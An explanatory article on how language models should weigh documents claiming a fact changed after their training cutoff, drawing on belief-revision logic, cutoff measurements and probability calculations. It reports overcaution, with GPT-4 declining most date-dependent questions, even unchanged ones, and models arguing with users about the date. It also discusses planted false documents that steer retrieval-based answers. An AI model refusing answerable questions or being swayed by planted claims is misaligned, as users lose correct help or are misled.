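# Claims That a Fact Has Recently Changed, and How They Override What a Language Model Knows

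## What is a change claim, and why can a model not rule it out?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns its facts from a vast body of text and then stops. Its training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Because events continue after the cutoff, people give models newer text to work from, such as news stories, search results or company records. This text often contains change claims, which are statements that a fact has changed since a given time, for example that a country has a new prime minister, a drug has a new recommended dose, or a player has a new team. A model often cannot tell from its own knowledge whether a change claim is true or false.

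A model can still be in use more than a year after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, a release date of 1 September 2026, and retirement no earlier than September 2027. *LLMLagBench (2025)*, a test for locating cutoffs, also found that models frequently have several partial cutoffs, left by different phases of training, rather than a single sharp one.

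A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it learned in training and can state without any text in front of it. The context is the text the model receives at the time of the question, such as a user's message, a document or the output of a tool. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the common practice of fetching documents relevant to a question and placing them in the context, so that the model can answer from them. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between memory and context, or between two texts in the context. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, that RAG is bound to run into such conflicts, because fetching a new document does not change the model's parameters.

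### Juan Soto's new team

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tests language models on facts that changed in 2025. In one example, a user asks which team the baseball player Juan Soto plays for. The model's closed-book answer, the one it gives with no document in front of it, is the San Diego Padres. One version of the test adds a document that correctly reports that Soto joined the New York Mets in 2025. Another adds a document that falsely reports that he joined the Chicago White Sox.

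The model's memory has Soto at the Padres, so it contradicts the claim that he moved to the Mets and the claim that he moved to the White Sox equally. Either move is plausible, since both clubs play in the same major league. Wallat and colleagues say a sensible model should accept the Mets claim, because players change teams and the question is about a time after the model's cutoff. The same reasoning applies to the White Sox claim, so they don't expect the model to reject it without some other cue.

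A change claim can also be implicit. A game report that mentions "Mets outfielder Juan Soto" in passing implies the same change of team that a headline about his signing states.

### "You are wrong" and "this has changed"

A document stating that Soto has left the Padres can be true even if every match report in the model's training text is accurate, because those reports are evidence about an earlier time. However many there are, they can't rule out a later move. If the document instead stated that Soto had never played for the Padres, it would contradict the reports, and the model could reasonably weigh all of them against that one document.

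Logicians drew this distinction in the early 1990s. The leading theory of belief change in the 1980s offered a single set of rules for incorporating a new fact into existing beliefs. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that revision and update need different rules. Revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. Update changes beliefs because the world has changed, and their example is an instruction to a payroll database to raise Joe's salary by 5%. A matching case of revision would be a clerk discovering that somebody mistyped Joe's salary on his first day. The raise leaves last year's figures correct for last year, whereas the clerk's discovery shows that they were always wrong.

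The two jobs can lead to different conclusions from the same sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example. Someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both, and then learns that there is a book on it. If this is further information about the table as it was, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that somebody has just put a book there, she should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may be underneath.

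Adding times to the sentences makes the difference between revision and update exact. Let p be "there is a book on the table", q be "there is a magazine on the table", t₁ be the earlier moment and t₂ the later one. The starting belief is that exactly one of p and q holds at t₁. Revision adds (p, t₁), so "not q at t₁" follows. Update adds (p, t₂), so "not q at t₁" does not follow, because the starting belief relates p and q only at t₁.

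Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that the usual contrast between a static and a changing world is somewhat misleading, and that what matters is whether the sentences specify a time. "The block is on the table" can be true today and false tomorrow, unless the sentence includes a time, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table."

With dates attached, the model's memory of Soto's team is something like (Padres, 2023), and the two documents give (Mets, 2025) and (White Sox, 2025). The documents contradict each other, but neither contradicts the memory unless we also assume that Soto stayed with the Padres. That assumption is reasonable when there is no news, and Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory includes a version of it, in which the most plausible state to follow a given state is the same state again. But it is a default assumption, and a report of a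 change is the kind of evidence that overrides it.

The theory of update does not settle whether to believe the report. In its standard form, it always accepts the new sentence because it assumes that the reported change really happened, as Aravanis and Koutras (2026) explain in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*. They work on a more cautious family of theories, which give each possible starting state a limited set of credible successors. Some of these theories can reject a report that leads outside the set and keep the old belief. This is closer to what a language model needs, but it does not help with Soto. The theory takes the set of credible successors as given, and any reasonable set would include both a move from the Padres to the Mets and a move from the Padres to the White Sox.

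Real cases can also mix the two types. Boutilier's *Generalized Update* (1995) describes a warehouse agent who believes that it is snowing on the road and expects the trucks to be late. A truck arrives on time. The truck's arrival is a change in the world, but the most likely explanation may be that it never snowed, so the agent should correct an old belief as well as add a new one. The Soto example is also mixed. Wallat and colleagues give their imagined model a cutoff at the end of 2024, but Soto had left the Padres a year before that and spent the 2024 season with the New York Yankees. From a full account of his move to the Mets, the model would learn that he has changed teams since the cutoff and that its memory was already out of date at the cutoff.

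A reader cannot always tell whether a piece of text calls for updating a belief that was once true or correcting one that was always false. In *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, Sakama and Inoue describe a reasoner who believes that the bird Tweety has a broken wing and then sees Tweety fly. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken, and the observation alone does not show which. A model faces the same problem with a bare sentence such as "Soto plays for the Mets", which gives no date and does not mention a move.

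### Where checking against memory fails

The obvious defence against false documents is to compare them with what one already knows. Xu and colleagues survey several defences, including an instruction telling the model to be wary of misinformation and to verify its memorised knowledge before it answers. This is good advice for events before the cutoff. A model with ordinary knowledge of baseball could reject a document in which Soto wins the 2019 World Series with the Houston Astros, because he won that series playing against them. If Soto had spent 2021 with the White Sox, the training text would mention it often, so the lack of any mention is also good evidence that he did not.

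If a claimed change happened after a model's training cutoff, the lack of any report of it in the training data is not evidence against it. Training data that ends in 2024 contains no match reports from 2025, whether or not Soto joined the White Sox. The model's memory would be the same either way, so it can't favour one answer over the other. The author of a claim about any fact that can change can easily put it beyond this check by adding a phrase such as "as of last month".

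Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between memory and context to either temporal misalignment, where the memory is old and the newer text is right, or misinformation, where the text is wrong. They judged the remedies available in 2024 ineffective because they did not distinguish between these causes. A model trained to follow its context will accept the false claim about the White Sox, while one trained to rely on its memory will still place Soto in San Diego.

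An experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how little information a model has for judging claims about events after its training cutoff. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff, to rate the believability of such claims from 1 to 7, answering as various American adults. They used 40 true claims and 240 false ones that another model had written. On average, the true claims scored only 0.77 points higher than the false ones. The gap was 0.28 points when the researchers counted only the false claims for which the model reported no reliable factual basis, and 1.27 points when they counted only those for which it reported general knowledge of the topic.

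The 0.28 gap is not fixed across models. GPT-4o-mini is old and weak by now, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.88 on the claims for which it reported no factual basis. The contrast between 0.28 and 1.27 suggests that memory can still help indirectly, by making some stories about a familiar subject less likely than others, even when it holds nothing about the event. Memory gives little help of this kind with Soto, since the false story is as ordinary as the true one.

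The check still works for facts that cannot change. Mutability is how likely a kind of fact is to change over time, and a birthplace has none. Soto was born in Santo Domingo. If a document says he was born in Havana, Wallat and colleagues expect a sensible model to reject the claim, whatever the document's date. The extra premise, that things stayed as they were, always holds for a birthplace, so news cannot override it. What was true in 2023 is still true in 2025, and the model's memory therefore contradicts the document. An author could still claim that the old records were always wrong, but that would be a request for revision, which the model can weigh against everything it learned about Soto's birth.

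Some facts can change in only one direction. Friedman and Halpern mention death and the breaking of a glass vase as changes that the standard theory of update cannot handle without modification. A model's memory gives it no grounds for ruling out a report that a living senator died last week, but excellent grounds for ruling out a report that a senator who died in 2009 took office last week.

### Four cases

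When a document disagrees with a model's memory about something that can change, the situation behind the disagreement may be any of these:

| Case | Example | Is the memory still right? | Is the document right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine update | Soto has joined the Mets | No | Yes |
| Fabricated update, nothing changed | Aaron Judge, who stayed with the Yankees, has joined the Boston Red Sox in 2025 | Yes | No |
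| Stale document | An article from summer 2024 has Soto at the Yankees | Depends on which is newer | It was, and no longer is |
| Real change, wrong new value | Soto has joined the White Sox | No | No |

A fabricated update is any false change claim, whether somebody invented it or made an honest mistake. The White Sox document is therefore a fabricated update too. It gets its own row because the model's memory is also wrong. Soto did leave the Padres, so a model that rejects the document and answers "Padres" from memory has resisted a false claim but still given a wrong answer. Anyone who tests models with such documents has to be careful when scoring that answer.

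The stale document poses a different problem, because it can mislead a model without anyone having done anything wrong. The 2024 article was accurate when it appeared and stayed accurate for one season. To a model whose knowledge stops at the Padres, it looks just like a genuine update. If the article carries a date and the model has some idea of today's date, the model can tell that the article might be stale.

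## How well does a model know today's date and the age of its own knowledge?

Suppose a model receives an article from March 2025 reporting that Juan Soto has joined the Mets. Whether the model's memory can count against the article depends on its training cutoff and today's date. If the cutoff is in 2026, the training text should mention the move many times, so the lack of any trace in memory is some reason to doubt the article. If the cutoff is in 2024 and today is in 2025, the move falls after the training text ends, so its absence from memory is not a reason for doubt. If today is still in 2024, the article is dated in the future, so something is wrong with it.

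A model has no clock, so it has to get both dates from text. One source is pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of its training text. Another is fine-tuning, the shorter phase after that, in which developers train it on examples of good answers, some of which mention a year. The third is the system prompt, the instructions that whoever runs an app places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the company's own apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. If a developer using the API forgets to add the date, the model has to guess it.

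System prompts can include recent news as well as the date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for that model, includes a notice that the company suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the training cutoff, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The notice thus gives both the change and its timing relative to the cutoff, which few documents do.

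### Declared and measured cutoffs

Developers publish cutoffs for many of their models, but they don't all define "cutoff" the same way. Anthropic lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Haiku 4.5 was therefore trained on some text about the five months in between, but Anthropic does not present its knowledge of those months as reliable.

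A published cutoff date may also cover only pretraining. Developers later collect data on which answers users prefer, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this data can leak a little information about events after the cutoff. The release date is a firm upper limit on the model's knowledge, unless someone updates the system prompt afterwards.

The alternative to trusting the published date is to quiz the model. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Its makers chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the press reported the story. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then divides the timeline wherever the average score shifts abruptly, with a penalty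 for each extra division so that it does not react to every bad week. The results for five models from 2024 and 2025 show how far the different dates can diverge:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
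| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The column with the models' own answers is the least useful. For more than half of the models in the full set, the stated cutoff is earlier than the last measured break, and for GPT-OSS-120B it is two years earlier. A model that makes this mistake will treat some events in its training data as if they happened after its cutoff.

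Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Separate phases of training probably don't explain the February 2023 break, because at least eleven models from nine developers have a break on either 19 or 26 February, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. It seems more likely that the questions get harder at that point, or that the web text all nine companies use changes. The later breaks differ from model to model, so they are better evidence about each one.

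Refusals also complicate the measurement. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of the questions before its first break and 77% after its last. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its pretraining text covers those events. A test of this kind would count that knowledge as missing.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, all about financial facts first made public that month. They fitted each model's accuracy across the months with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI declares a cutoff of 30 April 2026, reached its low level on the questions for June. GPT-5.6 Sol did so too, four months after its declared cutoff. To check that the questions had not become harder, the researchers also gave them to four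 much older models, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began after October 2025 and ended about eight months later, in June 2026, the month Anthropic declares as the model's cutoff. A single cutoff date doesn't show this gradual decline. The end date also varied by subject, from March for questions about market movements to June for industries and supply chains and August for economic policy.

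### Thin coverage of the last months

People keep writing about an event for years, so a training set that ends in June contains far less text about that May than one collected two years later would. The same may be true of new software versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the functions in successive versions of three popular Python libraries. Accuracy was flat across versions for functions that had stayed the same, but it fell towards the newest versions for functions that developers had added, altered or removed. Nearness to the cutoff did not explain the fall, which Cipollone and colleagues attributed to the way models are trained rather than to their size or ability. One possible reason is that less text about the newer versions existed at the time of training. If that is right, a recent fact can be poorly covered even when it is well before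 the cutoff.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data up to August 2025, which includes the first seven months of Donald Trump's second presidency. Yet the software developer Simon Willison reported in April 2026 that the model's system prompt had included a sentence stating that Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny that he was. Willison attributes the denial to the cutoff combined with the model's knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026.

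A model that rejects a claim because it has never heard of the event has less reason to do so when its training data covers that period thinly. Let k be the probability that the model would know of an event in a given month if it had happened, and assume that the model never recalls events that did not happen. Finding no trace of the event then multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − k. For a well-covered month with k = 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of their previous value. With k = 0.2, which might hold for an ordinary story from a month or two before the cutoff, they fall by only a fifth. After the cutoff, k is zero and the odds don't change. A model that assumed k = 0.9 right up to its cutoff would reject a good deal of true news from the last few months.

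### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year a model treats as the present. It uses two measures, the model's choice of verb tense and its answer to a direct question.

The tense task gives a model the opening "In 1960 there" and measures the probabilities of the next word. If "was" and "were" together are more probable than "is", "are" and "will" together, the model is treating 1960 as past. The test is repeated for other years. The implied current year is the first year y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future), where p_y(past) is the total probability of the past forms after "In y there" and p_y(future) is that of the present and future forms.

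Across 13 base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned), the implied year differed from the true end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. An earlier method, which compares how well a model predicts versions of the same text from different dates, was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, though the implied date for OLMo2-7B was then January 2029, five years too late.

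Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models answered inconsistently. OLMo2-1B, a small open model with data up to December 2023, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they added a constant to every four-digit number, the stated year moved by the same amount, to within a year. When they removed every example containing a year, the model settled on 2021. The stated year therefore depends heavily on the years in the fine-tuning data.

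A model that gives the year as 2023 because its training data ended in 2023 treats its cutoff as the present, which leaves no time after the cutoff for a claimed change to have happened. This is nearly always wrong for a model in real use, since people keep using models long after their cutoffs.

The usual remedy is to put a line giving the date in the system prompt. The researchers told models that the current year was some target year, and tried all 351 targets from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning had included such a line stated the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets, and the few matches may well be coincidences. Without that fine-tuning, the model stated the target year in 50.7% of cases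 and implied it in 1.4%.

Other models showed the same split. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched that year in 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best, stating the right year every time and matching its tenses to it in 53.3% of cases, but results did not improve steadily with model size. Fine-tuning on shifted years brought the year implied by a model's tenses exactly to the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the model's weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by its tenses, but no edit changed both. When the researchers traced the computation inside a model, they found that choosing a tense resembled recalling a fact about the year in the prompt, but they found no consistent pathway for the stated year.

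The 1.7% supports only narrow conclusions. The task measures which verb follows a phrase like "In 2031 there", with no document and no question about whether a fact might be out of date. A model could reason correctly that two years have passed since its cutoff and still choose the wrong tense. Most of the target years were also implausible, and how a model responds to being told that it is 1900 or 2250 is weak evidence of how it handles the ordinary gap of a year or so.

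The experiment does establish that a correct answer to "what year is it?" shows little about the rest of a model's behaviour. A developer who adds a date line and checks that the model can repeat it has tested only the behaviour that is easiest to change. Some models fail even this check, and have argued with users who told them the date. The experiment tested verb tenses, so it doesn't show how a date line affects whether a model accepts a document.

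### Holding the new fact and giving the old one

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer because it holds both an old fact and its replacement and prefers the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this parametric temporal conflict in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering five kinds of post, including head of state, chief executive and head coach. They then asked four small base models about each post without a date ("Who is the CEO of [company]?") and with a date from the new holder's time in office ("As of [date], who was the CEO of [company]?").

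They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two names. They counted a case as a conflict if the old name was more probable after the plain question but the new name was more probable after the dated one. To exclude names the model barely knew, they kept only records in which the new name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question. A token is a word or piece of a word, and an average of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

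Putting a short date before the plain question made the new name more probable than the old one in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases, depending on the model. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. This difference makes sense if models treat an earlier date as the present by default, since the instruction doesn't give a date.

Hossain and colleagues also copied a model's internal state at one layer from a run on the dated question into a run on the plain question. This switched the answer to the new name in 72% to 85% of cases. Adding a fixed adjustment to the internal state, computed from the effect of the date cue, switched the answer in 29% to 62% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% for a random adjustment of the same size.

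The 61–81% figure comes from cases the researchers selected because one dated question had already made the model favour the new name, so it shows how often a second, shorter date cue does the same. Conflicts were also fairly rare, making up 4% to 10% of the records that passed the filter. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name in more than half of all 8,746 records, but only 596 qualified as conflicts. When the models wrote freely, they often produced something other than a name, and no cue reliably led them to give the new name. The study shows that a model can hold the new fact and still prefer the old one, but its rates may not apply to the much larger models people use now.

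Even so, it affects how to interpret experiments in which a document appears to override a model's memory. Suppose a model names a company's former chief executive, then is given a dated article about the successor and names the successor. If the handover happened before the cutoff, the model may have learned the successor's name in training, and the article's date alone might have led it to give that name. An experimenter can check by asking the question again with the date but without the article. Inspecting the model's internal states can't yet replace this check, because the detector that Hossain and colleagues trained to spot conflicts from those states did little better than chance.

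For example, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 may say that Soto plays for the Padres, although its training text covers a full season of him playing for the Yankees. If it switches to "Yankees" after reading an article from August 2024, it may only be recalling what it had already learned. If it answers "White Sox" after reading the fabricated report, it must have taken the answer from the report, because Soto never played for them.

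## When is it right to believe the newer document?

Given today's date and its training cutoff, a model can calculate how much time its memory does not cover. To judge a claim that a fact changed during that time, it also needs estimates of how often facts of this kind change, and of how likely it would be to encounter such a document if the change had happened and if it had not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, combines these numbers. For many everyday facts, the result is that the newer document is much more likely to be right than the model's conflicting memory.

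### The odds of a real change

Suppose that facts of some kind change at a steady rate of λ a year. Over a very short time dt, a fact stays the same with probability 1 − λdt, and multiplying these probabilities over t years gives e^(−λt). If t years have passed since the cutoff, the chance that the fact has changed at least once is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

*HALO* (2025), a method for removing outdated facts from databases, derives a decay rate of this kind from a fact's half-life. A λ of 0.12 corresponds to a half-life of 5.8 years.

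The model then reads a document claiming that the fact has changed. Let r be the chance of meeting such a document if the change happened, and f the chance of meeting one if it did not. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a real change = p/(1 − p) × r/f

where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%.

This formula omits the amount of text supporting the model's memory, because reports from before the cutoff can't rule out a later change. If the memory was already out of date at the cutoff, as with Soto and the Padres, t should be measured from the last date the memory was right.

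Here are three cases with illustrative numbers. The first two concern a company's chief executive, with λ = 0.12 and a cutoff 18 months ago.

| Case | Chance of a change before reading | r | f | Chance after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, ordinary news | 16% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Chief executive, planted documents | 16% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Near-fixed fact, ordinary news | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% |

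With ordinary news, the odds that the company has a new chief executive start at about 0.2 to 1. The document is 90 times as likely to appear if the change happened as if it didn't, so the odds rise to almost 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The model should therefore use the name in the document instead of the one it learned in training.

Suppose somebody plants false announcements, so that the model would see one for half of the companies where nothing has changed. The document is then only 1.8 times as likely to appear after a real change as without one, so the model should still think the old chief executive is probably in place. The document's wording could be identical in both cases.

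The near-fixed fact might be which city is a country's capital. The source is as good as in the first case, and its report makes a change over 80 times more probable than before, but the report is still probably false. A model can, without inconsistency, accept a newspaper's report of a new chief executive but look for a second report before accepting the same newspaper's report of a new capital.

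Finding no report of a change is evidence against one. If the model searches the news for a change of chief executive and finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − f), and the chance of a change drops from 16% to 2%. The drop is this large only when r is high, and some reference sources have a very low r. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of questions about obscure facts in Wikidata, a large open database, in which about 75% of the company headquarters were out of date. For example, Wikidata still listed Roku in Los Gatos years after its 2019 move to San Jose. With r = 0.25, finding nothing lowers the chance of a change only to 13%. A positive report would still raise it to 83%, because false reports are much rarer than true ones.

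### A real change with the wrong name

The calculation so far covers only whether the fact has changed. But a user who asks who runs a company wants a name, and a document that correctly reports the departure may still name the wrong successor, just as the report that Soto had joined the White Sox was right that he had changed teams but named the wrong one.

This can easily happen without malice. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies*, a consultancy's study of such handovers, found that in 23% of cases the board named a successor only after the previous chief executive had left. Someone writing an article in that interval can correctly report the departure but guess the wrong successor.

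To include this possibility, split r into the chance of meeting a document with the right new name and the chance of meeting one with a wrong new name. In the ordinary-news case, let the 0.9 consist of 0.8 and 0.1. The probability that the named person has the job is then

(p × 0.8) / (p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.01)

which comes to 84%. There is an 11% chance that the company has a new chief executive whom the document does not name, and a 5% chance that nothing has changed. The two-way figure of 95% is correct for "the old name is wrong" and too high for "the new name is right".

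The gap is wider when somebody is planting documents. Suppose the planter targets companies equally often whether or not they have changed chief executive, and always gives a false name. Of the 0.9, planted documents now account for 0.5 and genuine ones for 0.4. The chance of a real change is still 26%, but the chance that the named person has the job is only 12%.

### How fast facts change

A λ of 0.12 is realistic for chief executives. It implies that 11.3% of them are replaced in a year, and Korn Ferry counted 411 changes in 2025 at more than 3,600 large and mid-sized companies worldwide, or 11%. The Conference Board, a business research group, projected 13% for 2025 at the large US companies in the S&P 500, up from 10% in 2024. Company directors change a little more slowly. ESG Dive reported that 8.6% were newly elected in 2025.

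Some facts that people ask about change faster. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, used 322 real search queries whose answers depend on the date, and 157 of the answers changed between 2018 and 2021. That is about 20% a year if the rate was steady, though the queries were selected for having answers that can change. Zhang and Choi also mention that basketball players often change teams every few years. The last row below assumes a change once every four years.

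| Kind of fact | Rate of change | λ | Chance of a change in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | 8.6% a year | 0.09 | 13% |
| Chief executive, worldwide | 11% a year | 0.12 | 16% |
| Chief executive, S&P 500 | 13% a year | 0.14 | 19% |
| Answer to a time-dependent search query | 49% in three years | 0.22 | 28% |
| Basketball player's team | Once in four years (assumed) | 0.25 | 31% |

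With r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, a change claim raises the probability of a change to 93% for the director and 98% for the basketball player. So a model mainly needs to distinguish facts like these from facts that hardly ever change, and doesn't need a precise λ for them.

The steady rate is a simplification even for chief executives. A λ of 0.12 implies that 30% of them leave within three years and that they stay 8.3 years on average. Korn Ferry found that 35% of those who left in 2025 had served less than three years, which is close, but their average time in the job was only 5.9 years.

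An average rate of change works much worse for elected offices. The chance of a new US president is tiny in most months and large on one January day every four years, so a model should use the election calendar instead. Sports contracts also have known end dates. If a model's training data includes a player's contract that was due to end just after its cutoff, the model should put the probability of a change well above the average for the sport.

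Facts can also change together. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a test with 7,995 questions built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which changed many facts about places at once. A model that treated each address as changing independently would start with a low p for each one. Once a model has good evidence of the reform, it should raise p for all the places the reform could have affected, including those that its documents don't mention.

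Edit histories measure how often text is revised, not how often facts change, so they are an unreliable source for λ. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles have a median life of 46 days, against 3,740 days for the structured data in the box beside the article. If every edit to those sentences recorded a change in the world, 46 days would mean more than five changes a year, but most of the edits presumably improve the wording or add detail.

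### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how long a statement would stay true. For "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", the correct answer is four years. Most of the useful training data came from dated Wikidata records, where the duration is the time between the start of one answer and the start of the next. On the search queries, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always gave the average. The mean error was still about eight years, so some of the errors were very large.

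They then used the predictions to correct the confidence of question-answering systems trained on 2018 data and tested on the answers for 2021. They multiplied a system's confidence in each answer by the predicted probability that the fact would stay the same over those three years, which is 1 − p in the notation used here. The accuracy of one system, T5, had dropped from 36.0% to 17.4%. The correction reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131. Lowering its confidence by the same amount on every question reduced the gap only to 0.180. Allowing for the passage of time therefore gave more than half of the improvement, and knowing which facts change quickly gave the rest.

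The predictions could also be used to decide when to look something up. A combined system answered from memory unless the predicted chance of a change was at least 50%, in which case it consulted a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. It got 20.5% of the questions right, compared with 19.6% for a system that always used Wikipedia. On 322 questions that difference is too small to matter, but the combined system used Wikipedia for only 45.7% of them. The 2023 version of GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of the same questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

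These systems are long obsolete, and the study covered only one three-year gap. Its method shows how far to lower trust in an old answer, but it doesn't include r or f, so a model can't use it alone to decide whether to believe a particular document that offers a new one.

### A prior instead of a rule

Many systems settle conflicts between memory and documents with a rule that the designer picks in advance, such as "follow the document" or "trust memory unless it is silent". Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no such rule can be right for every application. Let π be the share of documents that are right in some application, and let S(1) and S(0) be a rule's average scores on right and wrong documents. The rule's overall score is

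S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

which is a straight line in π. Someone who knows π can switch to whichever policy is best for it. The best achievable score is therefore a convex curve that lies on or above every one of these lines, and a rule that is best where documents are reliable falls below the curve where they are not.

GRACE tests models on questions that each come with several versions of the supporting facts, including a correct version and one with a wrong answer substituted. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with "I don't know" counting as zero. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the document or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on correct facts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored 40 on correct facts and −8 on wrong ones.

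AdaCAD pushes a model harder towards the document the more the document conflicts with the model's memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 66.8 on correct facts and −61.5 on wrong ones, while a plain prompt scored 55.7 and −19.1. The two methods' average scores are equal when about 79% of documents are right (π = 0.79), so AdaCAD is the better choice only above that share.

AdaCAD's weakness is that the size of a disagreement between the supplied facts and the model's memory doesn't show which is right. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average push towards them was 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 on questions it got wrong.

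Pham and Tran built a system that takes π as a setting. The model first writes down what it knows, six times over, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each statement is, partly from how often it recurs. The model then reports the document's answer and its own answer separately. A final component estimates the probability that each candidate is right and adjusts the document's candidate for the chosen π by adding a constant to its log-odds:

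new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of 0.25

The 0.25 is there because a quarter of the contexts in its training data were fully correct. The system answers only if the best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right, which is the break-even point under this scoring.

On GRACE it scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best rival method. It did worse where its assumptions failed. On questions about US housing law, where Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt. On ClashEval, a set of questions paired with web documents, 89% of which contain altered facts, the Llama version beat the plain prompt but lost to a method that ignores the document and declines 62% of the questions.

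On questions about facts that change over time, such as chief executives, owners and heads of government, the Qwen version scored 16.1 points lower than the plain prompt when the supplied facts were correct, because it sometimes answered from outdated memory instead. There were only 56 such questions, and the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 32.1 points. Pham and Tran recommend a π of 0.9 or higher where the documents are newer and authoritative, as with news, prices and regulations.

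That advice agrees with the odds calculation. In the ordinary-news case, the document's name has an 84% chance of being right and the remembered name a 5% chance, so a system set to π = 0.25 would start from a badly wrong prior. But a single π for a whole application is still too coarse, because the prior has to depend on the kind of fact as well as the source. In a news assistant, a setting of 0.9 would be about right for a new chief executive but far too high for a new birthplace. GRACE does not test this, because its wrong facts are mostly ones that a knowledgeable model can recognise, such as a delivery company owning the maker of Barbie, rather than plausible events from after the cutoff.

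The 50% threshold still applies, and sometimes neither name passes it. Take a basketball player four years after the cutoff, with λ = 0.25 and documents planted as before. The team in the document has a 34% chance of being right, and the remembered team has a 24% chance. There is a 42% chance that he has moved to some other team, so the model should answer "I don't know."

### When nobody knows f

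One objection is that a real model has no reliable estimate of f. Nobody gives it a count of the false change claims in circulation, and the probability it should assign depends heavily on that number.

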